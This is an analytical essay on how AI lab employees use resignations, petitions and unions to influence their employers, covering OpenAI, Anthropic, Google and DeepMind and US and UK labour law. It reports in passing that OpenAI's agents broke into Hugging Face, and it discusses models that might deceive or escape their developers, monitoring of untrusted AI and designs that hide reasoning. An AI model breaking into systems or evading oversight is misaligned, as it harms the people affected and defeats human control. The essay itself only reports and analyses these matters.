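Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that it had agreed in principle to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had dismissed him, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and two new directors joined him.

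The directors were unusually hard to pressure in this way because they ran a nonprofit and had no duty to protect anyone's investment. The signatories complained that directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", which suggests that they gave little weight to the financial loss. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have been left in charge of an almost empty organisation while the same people built the same technology outside any nonprofit's control.

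Besides the letter, there was pressure from OpenAI's investors to restore Altman, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not oppose his return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. But testimony in Musk's lawsuit supports the view that fear of departures was central. Nadella said he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had wanted Altman to stay, although she accused him of creating chaos and at times deceiving her.

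It is unknown how many employees would have left. Some told Business Insider the next month that few of their colleagues had wanted to work at Microsoft. Their reluctance may not have weakened the threat, because even a modest chance of losing nearly all the staff was alarming.

The staff revolt at OpenAI showed that employees have leverage, but they used it to restore Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board had tried to hold to account. They were not rejecting safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it, and many who signed the staff letter were angry that the directors would not explain their decision. Even so, later directors know that they could lose the company if they dismiss Altman.

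Researchers who wanted to stop a launch could not count on the same conditions. In 2023 employees, executives, investors and the largest business partner all wanted the same result, which protected the value of everyone's shares. A dispute over a dangerous but profitable model would set many of them against the researchers. A rival might hire the best researchers, but it would probably not offer jobs to 700 people who wanted fewer launches.

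### Elite researchers and OpenAI's politics in 2026

A weaker form of the same pressure may have influenced OpenAI's political positions. Curi reported in October 2026 that a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies. Researchers and employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation and pro-regulation candidates towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

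Curi's other example is a political donation by Brockman and his wife. They had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules it thinks would unduly constrain or delay AI development, and had promised another $25 million for 2026. Some researchers openly criticised the group. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the couple had withdrawn the 2026 pledge.

The donation is the better case, because there is a public record of what Brockman had intended. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) also reports that he gave a reason, calling the group a "distraction" at OpenAI. This probably means that staff were arguing about it.

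But other pressures had built up over the same months. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, citing WIRED, described staff discomfort as early as February and an online campaign, QuitGPT, that urged customers to cancel ChatGPT over Brockman's support for Trump. Brockman acknowledged the disagreement at the time but did not withdraw the pledge. By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and OpenAI was publicly asking for federal safety rules, so a large gift to opponents of regulation had become embarrassing outside the company as well.

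The concession also saved Brockman the $25 million he had pledged, and it left the first donation in place. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found in October that Leading the Future was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI described the Brockmans' giving as personal, so the company did not formally concede anything.

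OpenAI also rejected the claim about regulation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company had a lot of internal debate but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove its positions. Researchers could still have had influence, since they see what the technology does and tell executives about it, but the spokesperson's account suggests that information may have mattered more than any threat to leave. Curi's sources also gave a simpler explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and preferred to shape it.

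People in Washington disagreed about how far the researchers' influence went. One source close to the administration complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. The first source had no reason to flatter the researchers, but may have had a reason to blame them for a difficult negotiation. On this evidence, researchers probably contributed to both changes, but nobody has shown that either would not have happened without them. Neither change concerned the training or release of a model, where the company would give up far more by conceding.

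Staff also can't bargain over a plan they haven't heard of. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft federal bill. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have a training run halted, and only through one court in Washington. Wiblin thought the secrecy made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. After the text leaked and critics attacked it online, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure, because the promised changes did not appear to let states halt a model themselves.

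OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the day before Curi's article appeared, which also shows that researchers' influence has limits. Executives evidently thought they could manage without those three and cope with any effect on morale.

### Pay, vesting and share listings

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest over time, meaning that an employee owns them only once she has stayed long enough. A researcher who quits just before a vesting date loses the shares due to vest that day, so her threat to leave is least believable just before the date and most believable just after. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that companies offer to top researchers. A company that shortens the wait to attract a researcher also makes it cheaper for her to leave.

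Vested shares make an employee rich enough to leave, but they also give her a reason to want the company to prosper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher owns shares worth $20 million and demands a release delay that would reduce the share price by 5 per cent. The delay would cost her $1 million. She may still demand it, but she will probably look harder for reasons to think the model is safe.

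A share listing gives employees more leverage. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, as OpenAI was doing in November 2023, so they have reason to stay and keep quiet until then. After a listing they can sell on the open market, usually once an initial ban on sales by insiders has ended. An employee with $20 million in the bank can afford to resign, or to object and risk dismissal. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may therefore lead to more departures and bolder objections in 2027. It also creates a public share price that would fall if a respected team left, so executives have more to lose.

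Employers can also use shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they already owned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, believing that he was giving up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take their shares.

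### Resignation as a signal

A researcher who has resigned can no longer threaten to leave, but she can still inform people. Outsiders, who can't inspect unreleased models, can see whether someone who has worked with such models gives up a good job because of them.

How much they should learn from this depends on who else might resign in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a given researcher is seriously alarmed. An alarmed researcher has a 2 per cent chance of resigning with a public warning, and a calm one has a 0.2 per cent chance. After such a resignation, the probability that the researcher is alarmed is

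(0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.002) ≈ 0.81.

If attention or a better job would tempt 1 per cent of calm researchers to do the same, the figure is only 46 per cent. A warning is more informative when the researcher gives up money to make it, because few calm people would do so. But even a sincere resignation shows only what the researcher believes, and she may be wrong about the danger.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, hours after Sutskever announced that he was leaving. The two had led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and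 processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members to other groups. Within two weeks, Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar research. OpenAI lost a leading scientist to a competitor, and the prospect of such a loss is a large part of what makes any threat to leave serious for a company. For the colleagues who stayed, the first result was losing their own team, much as Hirschman would have expected.

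OpenAI set up its board's Safety and Security Committee on the day Leike announced his new job. The timing suggests a response to criticism, but the company was also dealing with Sutskever's departure and the report about its exit agreements, and had just begun training a new frontier model. Leike probably helped make a gesture of this kind necessary. The committee later became the strongest formal check on OpenAI's launches, but its present power owes more to the attorneys general, who helped make it last, than to him.

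Jacob Coxon was much less prominent when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, which makes models more capable, rather than on safety. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

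Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear privately. He urged fellow researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He wanted companies to coordinate. He also thought even a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

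Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon feared what Anthropic would do under more pressure but had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon did not accuse the company of a particular breach, and he rejects the label of whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets. His warning carried weight because of his position and what he gave up. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

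Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At a Stanford event in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why, and Coxon answered, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money". The exchange, reported in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, weakened his moral authority somewhat. It did less harm to the credibility of his warning, because a successful campaign to slow OpenAI down would probably make his shares worth less. The warning still went against his financial interest, though he gave up less money than he could have.

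The response inside the companies made Coxon's claim more credible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements that week. A New York Times article republished by The Irish Times quoted an Anthropic employee as writing that "Jacob took the group chat public". Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development.

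Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development of AI. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Altman had already told employees that week that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* presents Coxon as the person who prompted these events. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

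Coxon's influence was probably smaller than the order of events suggests. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic had already promised to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. That summer's break-ins had frightened researchers across the industry. After deciding to leave, Coxon also sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, and a network of researchers at nonprofits amplified his posts. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August without causing a similar reaction, although he later issued much the same warning.

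Coxon's resignation most clearly changed what insiders were willing to say in public. It probably also affected when executives spoke, since Amodei responded to him directly and Altman had to face a worried staff. There is much less evidence that it changed a decision to train or release a model. Coxon himself is sceptical, and said in November that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If he is right, executives fear departures but have found that sympathetic words are enough to prevent them.

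### The case for quitting

The simplest reason to quit is to stop contributing. A researcher who thinks her work makes a catastrophe more likely can slow that work a little by leaving, if the company would struggle to replace her. The effect is larger if she trains models than if she tests them, and it disappears if she takes the same job at a competitor.

Leaving also lets a researcher speak freely. A company can stop an employee from talking to journalists about her research, or persuade her to use milder words. Colleagues and officials may also reasonably wonder how dangerous the technology can be if the people who call it dangerous keep building it. Resigning is clearer evidence that she believes her own warnings than any internal memo, because everyone can see that she left.

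Former employees can go on to useful work elsewhere. Kokotajlo founded a group that forecasts how AI might develop, and Benton joined the evaluator METR. Wiblin argues that pressure from staff, former staff and journalists has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He thinks this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys". He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out.

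Resigning becomes less effective each time. Journalists covered Coxon's resignation because they were surprised that an ordinary pre-training researcher would give up his job. The twentieth such resignation would be less surprising, and by then the companies would have hired replacements who were less likely to object.

### The case for staying

Coxon said at Stanford that he might have had more impact if he had stayed and done safety research, and that he might return to an AI company. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who helped start a group for concerned AI staff, advised people who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

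*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) gives the fullest argument for staying, and it doesn't rely on leverage. Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. He imagines a company where ten employees are seriously worried that its AI systems might act against human interests, and argues that they could still reduce the danger substantially. His argument depends on several premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

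He begins by assuming that at least one leading company, whether the one with the most advanced models or one of several near the front, will be careless. It is in a great hurry and talks about AI risk in general, but does little about the possibility that its own models might deceive it or escape. Commercial pressure makes this plausible, and anyone who expects it has a reason to prepare for companies that won't listen.

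He then supposes that the company lets employees start projects without much permission, as many start-ups do. The ten have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. In terms of the bargaining condition, losing them would do the company very little harm, so they ask only for things that would be almost no burden to it.

The argument therefore depends on safety measures that work with few resources. In Shlegeris's scenario, the team has about 3 per cent of the company's computing power, and the company will drop any measure that complicates other people's work. He thinks some methods of monitoring and restricting AI systems meet these conditions, because one team can handle most of the complexity itself. The ten people on the team could also gather evidence of danger that might persuade their colleagues, and try to build a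 model trustworthy enough to take over some of the safety research.

He also expects help from outside a careless company, where many more people worry about AI catastrophe than inside it. They can design techniques for the ten to install. A more cautious company that has fallen behind might do more good by developing safety methods that the leader could adopt than by perfecting its own. This only works if someone inside the leading company is willing and able to use what outsiders send.

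The last premise is that nobody would replace the ten if they left. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many employees would try to introduce reasonable safeguards that one more person adds much less. By that reasoning, Coxon's departure from Anthropic did less harm than the same departure from a careless company would have, especially as he wasn't working on safety.

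Readers who replied to Shlegeris objected most strongly to the premise about measures that place little burden on the company. One with experience of Google argued that almost nothing useful leaves everybody else's work unchanged, since even asking for information takes up a colleague's time. He granted that the team might monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact, which would slow fewer people down. He also thought the team would get far less than 3 per cent of the computing power. In a company with 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1 per cent, and a company that cares little about their work would give them less than their share, perhaps 0.3 per cent. He added that this might still be enough to do useful work.

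Who the ten people are also matters. Shlegeris accepted that at least some would need hustle and political skill, which are unusual but not unknown among safety researchers. Ten people who happened to remain after their colleagues resigned might achieve little. The company might block their attempts to publish evidence of danger, or decide that people who worry about such things cause trouble and stop hiring them.

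People give various reasons for leaving such companies, and not all describe a choice between protest and influence. Shlegeris had talked to many who had left, and most had found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another reader counted about six who publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former employee replied that he had left partly because he did not trust OpenAI's leaders, and not because of its safety policies, which he thought were hard to get right. Someone in his position who stayed to install safeguards would have to depend on executives he didn't trust.

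The arguments for staying and for leaving are easier to reconcile when applied to particular people. A researcher who can install a safeguard that nobody else would install has a strong reason to stay, at least while the company lets her. One who trains more capable models and is alarmed by them has little reason to stay, unless she and her colleagues are prepared to bargain. She should probably make her demand before she resigns, while the company can still make a concession to keep her. But companies will stop believing threats to leave if nobody ever does, so people who quit may strengthen the position of colleagues who stay. Coxon's departure had its greatest effect when people still at Anthropic said he was right.

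Both strategies would become less effective if AI systems took over most research. One reply to Shlegeris describes a company that needs only a tiny core of trusted people and develops its most powerful system in secret, perhaps for fear of leaks. The other employees could leave without endangering the project, so threatening to do so would give them little leverage. They could not install safeguards in the system, and if they resigned in protest, they would have little to tell the public because they would know nothing about the project. Researchers who want binding commitments from their employers, such as a right to delay a launch, therefore have a reason to demand them while the companies still need most of their staff.

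## Petitions, refusals and unions within one company

Researchers who want binding commitments from an employer usually start with a letter to the chief executive rather than a threat to resign. A letter is easy to sign and almost as easy for managers to ignore. The campaign succeeds if it makes ignoring the staff worse for the company than conceding. Google's employees have been trying to do this since 2018. In that time the company has given up a Pentagon contract, ignored several petitions and dismissed protesters, and some of its staff are now trying to form a union.

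### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Some engineers found out within months and discussed it on internal forums. Google encouraged staff to argue openly, so the news soon reached employees who weren't involved in the contract. According to the law professor Kate Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, employees asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest.

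They also wrote an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About 3,100 people had signed it when the New York Times reported on it in April 2018. By mid-May nearly 4,000 had, roughly one in twenty of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 why collective action can grow very large or hardly start. Imagine 100 employees who will each sign a petition only after a certain number of others have. One is willing to sign first, another needs one earlier signature, another needs two, and so on up to 99. Each signature prompts the next until all 100 have signed. If the person who needed one earlier signature needed two instead, the first employee would sign and nobody would follow, although opinion in the group would have hardly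 changed. A company can therefore stop a petition by frightening a few early signatories, or by making it harder for staff to see how many colleagues agree with them.

Signing a petition did not interrupt the work, but some employees went further. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", which physically isolates sensitive data. Google needed the air gap to win more military work. About a dozen employees resigned over Maven. Refusals and resignations are harder for managers to ignore than signatures because they have to find other people with the same skills who are willing to do the job.

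Customers and potential recruits then learned of the dispute from the press. Executives had foreseen the publicity. In emails that journalists later obtained, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google's cloud business, urged colleagues not to mention AI when they publicised the contract. Google initially told staff that the contract was small and that the technology was not for offensive use. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, announced that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later, Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but allowed other work for the military.

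The evidence that employees influenced the decision is unusually strong because executives' earlier plans are on record. In emails, executives put the contract's initial value at about $15 million and expected it to grow to $250 million a year. That was only about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue, so Google gave up little revenue by conceding. The principles affected a larger opportunity that October, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

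The campaign changed what Google did, but other contractors continued Maven. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the military has reportedly used the programme for targeting in the Iran war.

### Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Google's Dragonfly, a search app for China that would block results on subjects such as human rights and protest. Only a few hundred employees had known about it. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for ordinary staff to take part in ethics reviews and to get enough information to decide whether to work on a project. At least one research scientist, Jack Poulson, resigned. Pichai told Congress in December that Google had no plans to launch in China, and in July 2019 another executive said the company had terminated the project.

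Daily Maverick's *Google Protest Leader Meredith Whittaker Is Leaving the Company* (2019) credits staff protests with ending both Dragonfly and the Pentagon contract. The claim is weaker for Dragonfly, because Vice President Mike Pence had publicly told Google to stop and politicians from both parties were questioning its executives. The Intercept also reported that Google's privacy staff found the project team studying searches from a Chinese website without the usual review. After the privacy staff complained, the team lost access to the data and could not easily continue. If that account is right, a small group with a formal role in reviewing products may have done as much to end the project as the 1,400 signatories. Google did not give ordinary employees the role in ethics reviews that they had asked for.

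### Explanations of the early successes

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of such campaigns and concluded that their successes depended on AI researchers having a coherent shared culture and on employers competing for a limited supply of researchers. Belfield drew the first condition from research on epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who influence policy because they share beliefs and others recognise their expertise. He drew the second from research on how workers organise and bargain. He considered both conditions crucial to future campaigns, but thought the prospects of those campaigns were uncertain.

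In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan asked why workers should have a say. They examined about a decade of protests over AI and divided the handling of a harm into identifying it, deciding what to do and responding. They focused on harms that occur even when a system works as intended. An engineer can fix a bug without a protest, but people disagree about whether accurate analysis of drone footage is a harm, and therefore about who should decide.

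Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found workers claiming a part in that decision on three grounds: an AI system affected them directly, they had built it, or they knew how it behaved from working closely with it. A warehouse worker whose shifts an algorithm sets can make the first claim, while Google's engineers relied mostly on having built the technology. They concluded that workers have a unique role in identifying and reducing harm. The protests they studied are good evidence that workers notice harms, but managers don't have to act on what workers notice.

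### Dismissals, layoffs and the end of the weapons pledge

Google had begun to resist before these studies appeared. Meredith Whittaker, who led its Open Research group and was among the most prominent Maven protesters, helped organise a mass walkout over sexual harassment in November 2018. About six months later, she and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, accused the company of retaliation. Whittaker said her manager had told her to abandon her work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating, and Whittaker left in July 2019, according to Daily Maverick. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter, but she did not return.

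Google treated protesting staff more harshly in 2024, when employees occupied its offices over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract held jointly with Amazon to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. It fired 28 employees, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Clarissa Redwine, a labour organiser, has said that some of those fired were bystanders. Google said at the time that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity.

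Layoffs weakened staff elsewhere. In a November 2026 interview with Ashley Smith, Tan was much less hopeful than in his earlier study. He said executives had at first sympathised with activists and conceded to them, but grew tired of being told how to run their businesses. When interest rates rose after the pandemic, they cut jobs to restore profits. Elon Musk fired 80 per cent of Twitter's workforce, targeting the AI ethics and human rights teams among others, and Tan argued that other executives followed his example. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) concludes from the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 that an ethics worker is vulnerable if her standing depends entirely on one employer. Technology companies laid off nearly 400,000 more people between the start of 2025 and June 2026, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026).

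In February 2025 Alphabet removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and another executive wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Staff had won the written pledge in 2018, but no right to be consulted before the company withdrew it. A contract or an agreement with a regulator would have been harder to undo.

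These events fit Belfield's explanation fairly well, since staff won less as their bargaining power fell. But Tan acknowledged that frontier researchers remained scarce, and executives ignored many of them too. Companies also had more to lose than before by conceding to staff. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract. When it agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks, several competitors were signing similar deals, and the Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic for refusing.

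### Google DeepMind's staff

The removal of the pledge persuaded some employees at DeepMind's London headquarters that they needed a union. Staff had already tried petitions. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the staff, had signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. That was about the same share of the workforce as had signed the Maven letter, yet DeepMind kept the contracts. A DeepMind developer told The National that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each and given "non-answers" at staff meetings.

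In April 2026 about 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified military work, but the company went ahead with its Pentagon deal. Senior managers had told Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, that Google would not agree to such a deal, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Turner resigned in June. Researcher Andreas Kirsch and research engineer Sofia Liguori left in October. Google replied that it reviews government contracts under a consistent process and gives employees safe ways to raise concerns.

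In early May, the organisers asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, as their joint representatives. They also wanted the weapons pledge restored, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 98 per cent supported the bid in a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind. The rest of the staff had not voted, so the figure is weak evidence of their views. One researcher told Nolan that a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or a seat on Alphabet's board, could restore the influence they had lost.

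Negotiations went badly. DeepMind refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service (Communication Workers Union, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). The company sent human resources staff to the first meeting on 1 July, but no senior executives. In a letter read out there, employees alleged that Google had closed or reconfigured internal chat groups, stopped staff replying to company-wide messages about the union and reprimanded people who got round the restrictions. A company spokesperson said the right people had attended and that employees had other channels for discussing their views (Khalili, *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start*, 2026). If the allegations are true, the restrictions would have stopped potential supporters from finding out how many others there were, much as in Granovetter's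 example.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a recognition ballot. The committee first has to decide whether the unions have enough support. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. On 1 December, Steinhorn expected a ballot soon and put the number of staff at 1,200 (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). The unions would win if more people voted for recognition than against it.

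But winning recognition would not give staff a say over military contracts. Under Britain's Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, compulsory recognition covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the employer agrees to more. DeepMind has argued that any bargaining must stay within those limits. The right to refuse projects may be the organisers' most realistic demand, because it concerns what a manager can order an employee to do and DeepMind could grant it without cancelling a contract.

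DeepMind staff have also discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly. A strike would hurt the company more than a petition would, but British law protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about employment matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. An objection to the Pentagon as a customer might not qualify. Liguori nevertheless told Democracy Now! that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike that year, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The day after Google announced the deal, she had stopped work by herself, using sick leave and holiday.

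Her resignation may have achieved something the petitions had not. She revealed that DeepMind's researchers had signed lifelong promises not to disparage the company, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend those contracts. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the organisers, also writes that DeepMind has avoided layoffs for years because it fears losing staff. If so, its researchers have more leverage than most Google employees, but they have still not changed a military contract.

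### What American labour law protects

Most frontier AI companies are American, and the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs how their staff may organise. It gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", which lawyers call concerted activity. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who were fired after walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop without following any formal procedure.

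The action has to concern the workers' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this could include political appeals, such as a leaflet on the minimum wage, but not if their connection to those interests is too weak. More than 1,600 Meta employees were clearly within the law when they signed a petition in 2026 against using records of their computer activity to train AI models. Researchers who want to delay a model because it might help criminals attack hospitals are trying to protect the public. They would have a better case if they could show that the launch also endangered them at work or forced them to break professional rules.

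Workers can also lose protection if they occupy the employer's property or refuse some tasks while still being paid for others. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court let a television company dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Researchers who publicly call their company's model dangerous, without connecting this to their own working conditions, could be in a similar position.

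Supervisors have no protection under the Act, and neither do managers who make company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court treated professors as managers because they effectively controlled courses, admissions and grading. Senior researchers who direct large teams may already fall outside the Act. If a company gave its researchers a veto over releases, they might lose their legal protection against dismissal for organising.

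A recognised union adds further rights. A union normally gains recognition by winning a majority of the votes cast in a secret ballot. The company must then bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other conditions, and share the information needed for bargaining, but it does not have to agree to anything. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, but union contracts usually require just cause. Members can also bring a representative to an interview that might lead to discipline, which would matter to a researcher suspected of a leak. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, limited this right to unionised workplaces in 2004.

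But a company need not bargain over most decisions about its products. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court gave "product type and design" as an example of a choice that affects employment only indirectly. Applied to demands that AI researchers might make, the rules probably work as follows:

| Demand | Protection for employees who protest together | Company's duty to bargain with a recognised union |
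|---|---|---|
| Stop recording staff's computer use to train models | Strong | Probably |
| Give staff a fair hearing before dismissing them for a leak | Strong | Yes |
| Hire more people for an overworked safety team | Good, if the complaint is about workload | Uncertain |
| Limit the automation of researchers' jobs | Good | At least over the effects on staff |
| Delay the release of a dangerous model | Weak | No |
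| End a military contract | Weak | No |

### The proposal for employee organisations

In November 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed that AI researchers use these rights without forming a conventional union. Two or more employees could declare themselves an "OpenAI Safety Union", or a "Research Council" if they found "union" too adversarial, and make demands together. They would not need a ballot because the company could not easily replace them.

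The post suggests starting with demands that also concern working conditions, such as whistleblower protection, safety team staffing and the automation of AI research. The last of these might attract colleagues who worry about their jobs but not about catastrophe. An organisation could also press companies to keep the promises they made in September 2026, for instance by setting a date for giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. It could demand information on how much computing power goes to safety, or object when the company dismisses researchers unfairly. Even staff who trust their executives might join, because a company's promises are more believable if people inside it will protest when it breaks them.

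In the post's most ambitious example, OpenAI's researchers could refuse to build a looped transformer, a model that passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so may write out less of its reasoning for people to check. If Altman replied that Anthropic would build one first, they could ask Anthropic's researchers to threaten to strike if it tried. According to the post, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead, but the hope is that such a deal would give governments something to build on.

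Much of the proposal's legal summary is right. Two employees can engage in concerted activity, the company may not dismiss them for lawfully organising, and a strike over a purely public danger would lose protection. If employees strike lawfully over conditions such as pay, the company can hire permanent replacements, but under *Laidlaw*, a 1968 Labor Board decision, strikers who offer to return keep a right to suitable jobs as these become vacant. The proposal is less accurate here, because it says the company can fire the strikers once their jobs are filled.

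The plan to refuse a particular design is a bigger problem. Researchers who declined to work on looped transformers but continued with everything else would probably be staging a partial strike, which the Act does not protect. They would be safer in this respect if they stopped all work, though their demand would still have to concern their working conditions. The Act also excludes supervisors and managers, which the proposal overlooks, and these may include some of the people whose departure the company fears most.

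Executives who welcomed such an organisation would also need to be careful, because the Act forbids employers to dominate or finance a body that deals with them over working conditions. Unions have some exemption from antitrust law, but they can lose it by combining with employers to restrain competition. The post concedes that a "nod-and-wink deal" between two chief executives would be legally risky, but argues that a court case might take longer than developing human-level AI and that any penalty would probably be weak. Researchers on work visas may find this less reassuring than the post's author does.

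The post argues mainly that researchers are so scarce that a company would not dare to fire dozens of them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests that a small group can't count on this. The post says they were accused of leaking and that the accusation now seems false, but OpenAI has defended the dismissals. An organisation would have to grow quickly to a size at which the company could no longer remove its founders.

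### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin announced it two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten reports that it already supports interested employees and is looking into other ways to organise. There appears to be no public account of a company changing a decision because of it. Because the group extends beyond one employer, it could survive the dismissal of organisers at any single company, a protection that the ethics teams reduced by layoffs had lacked.

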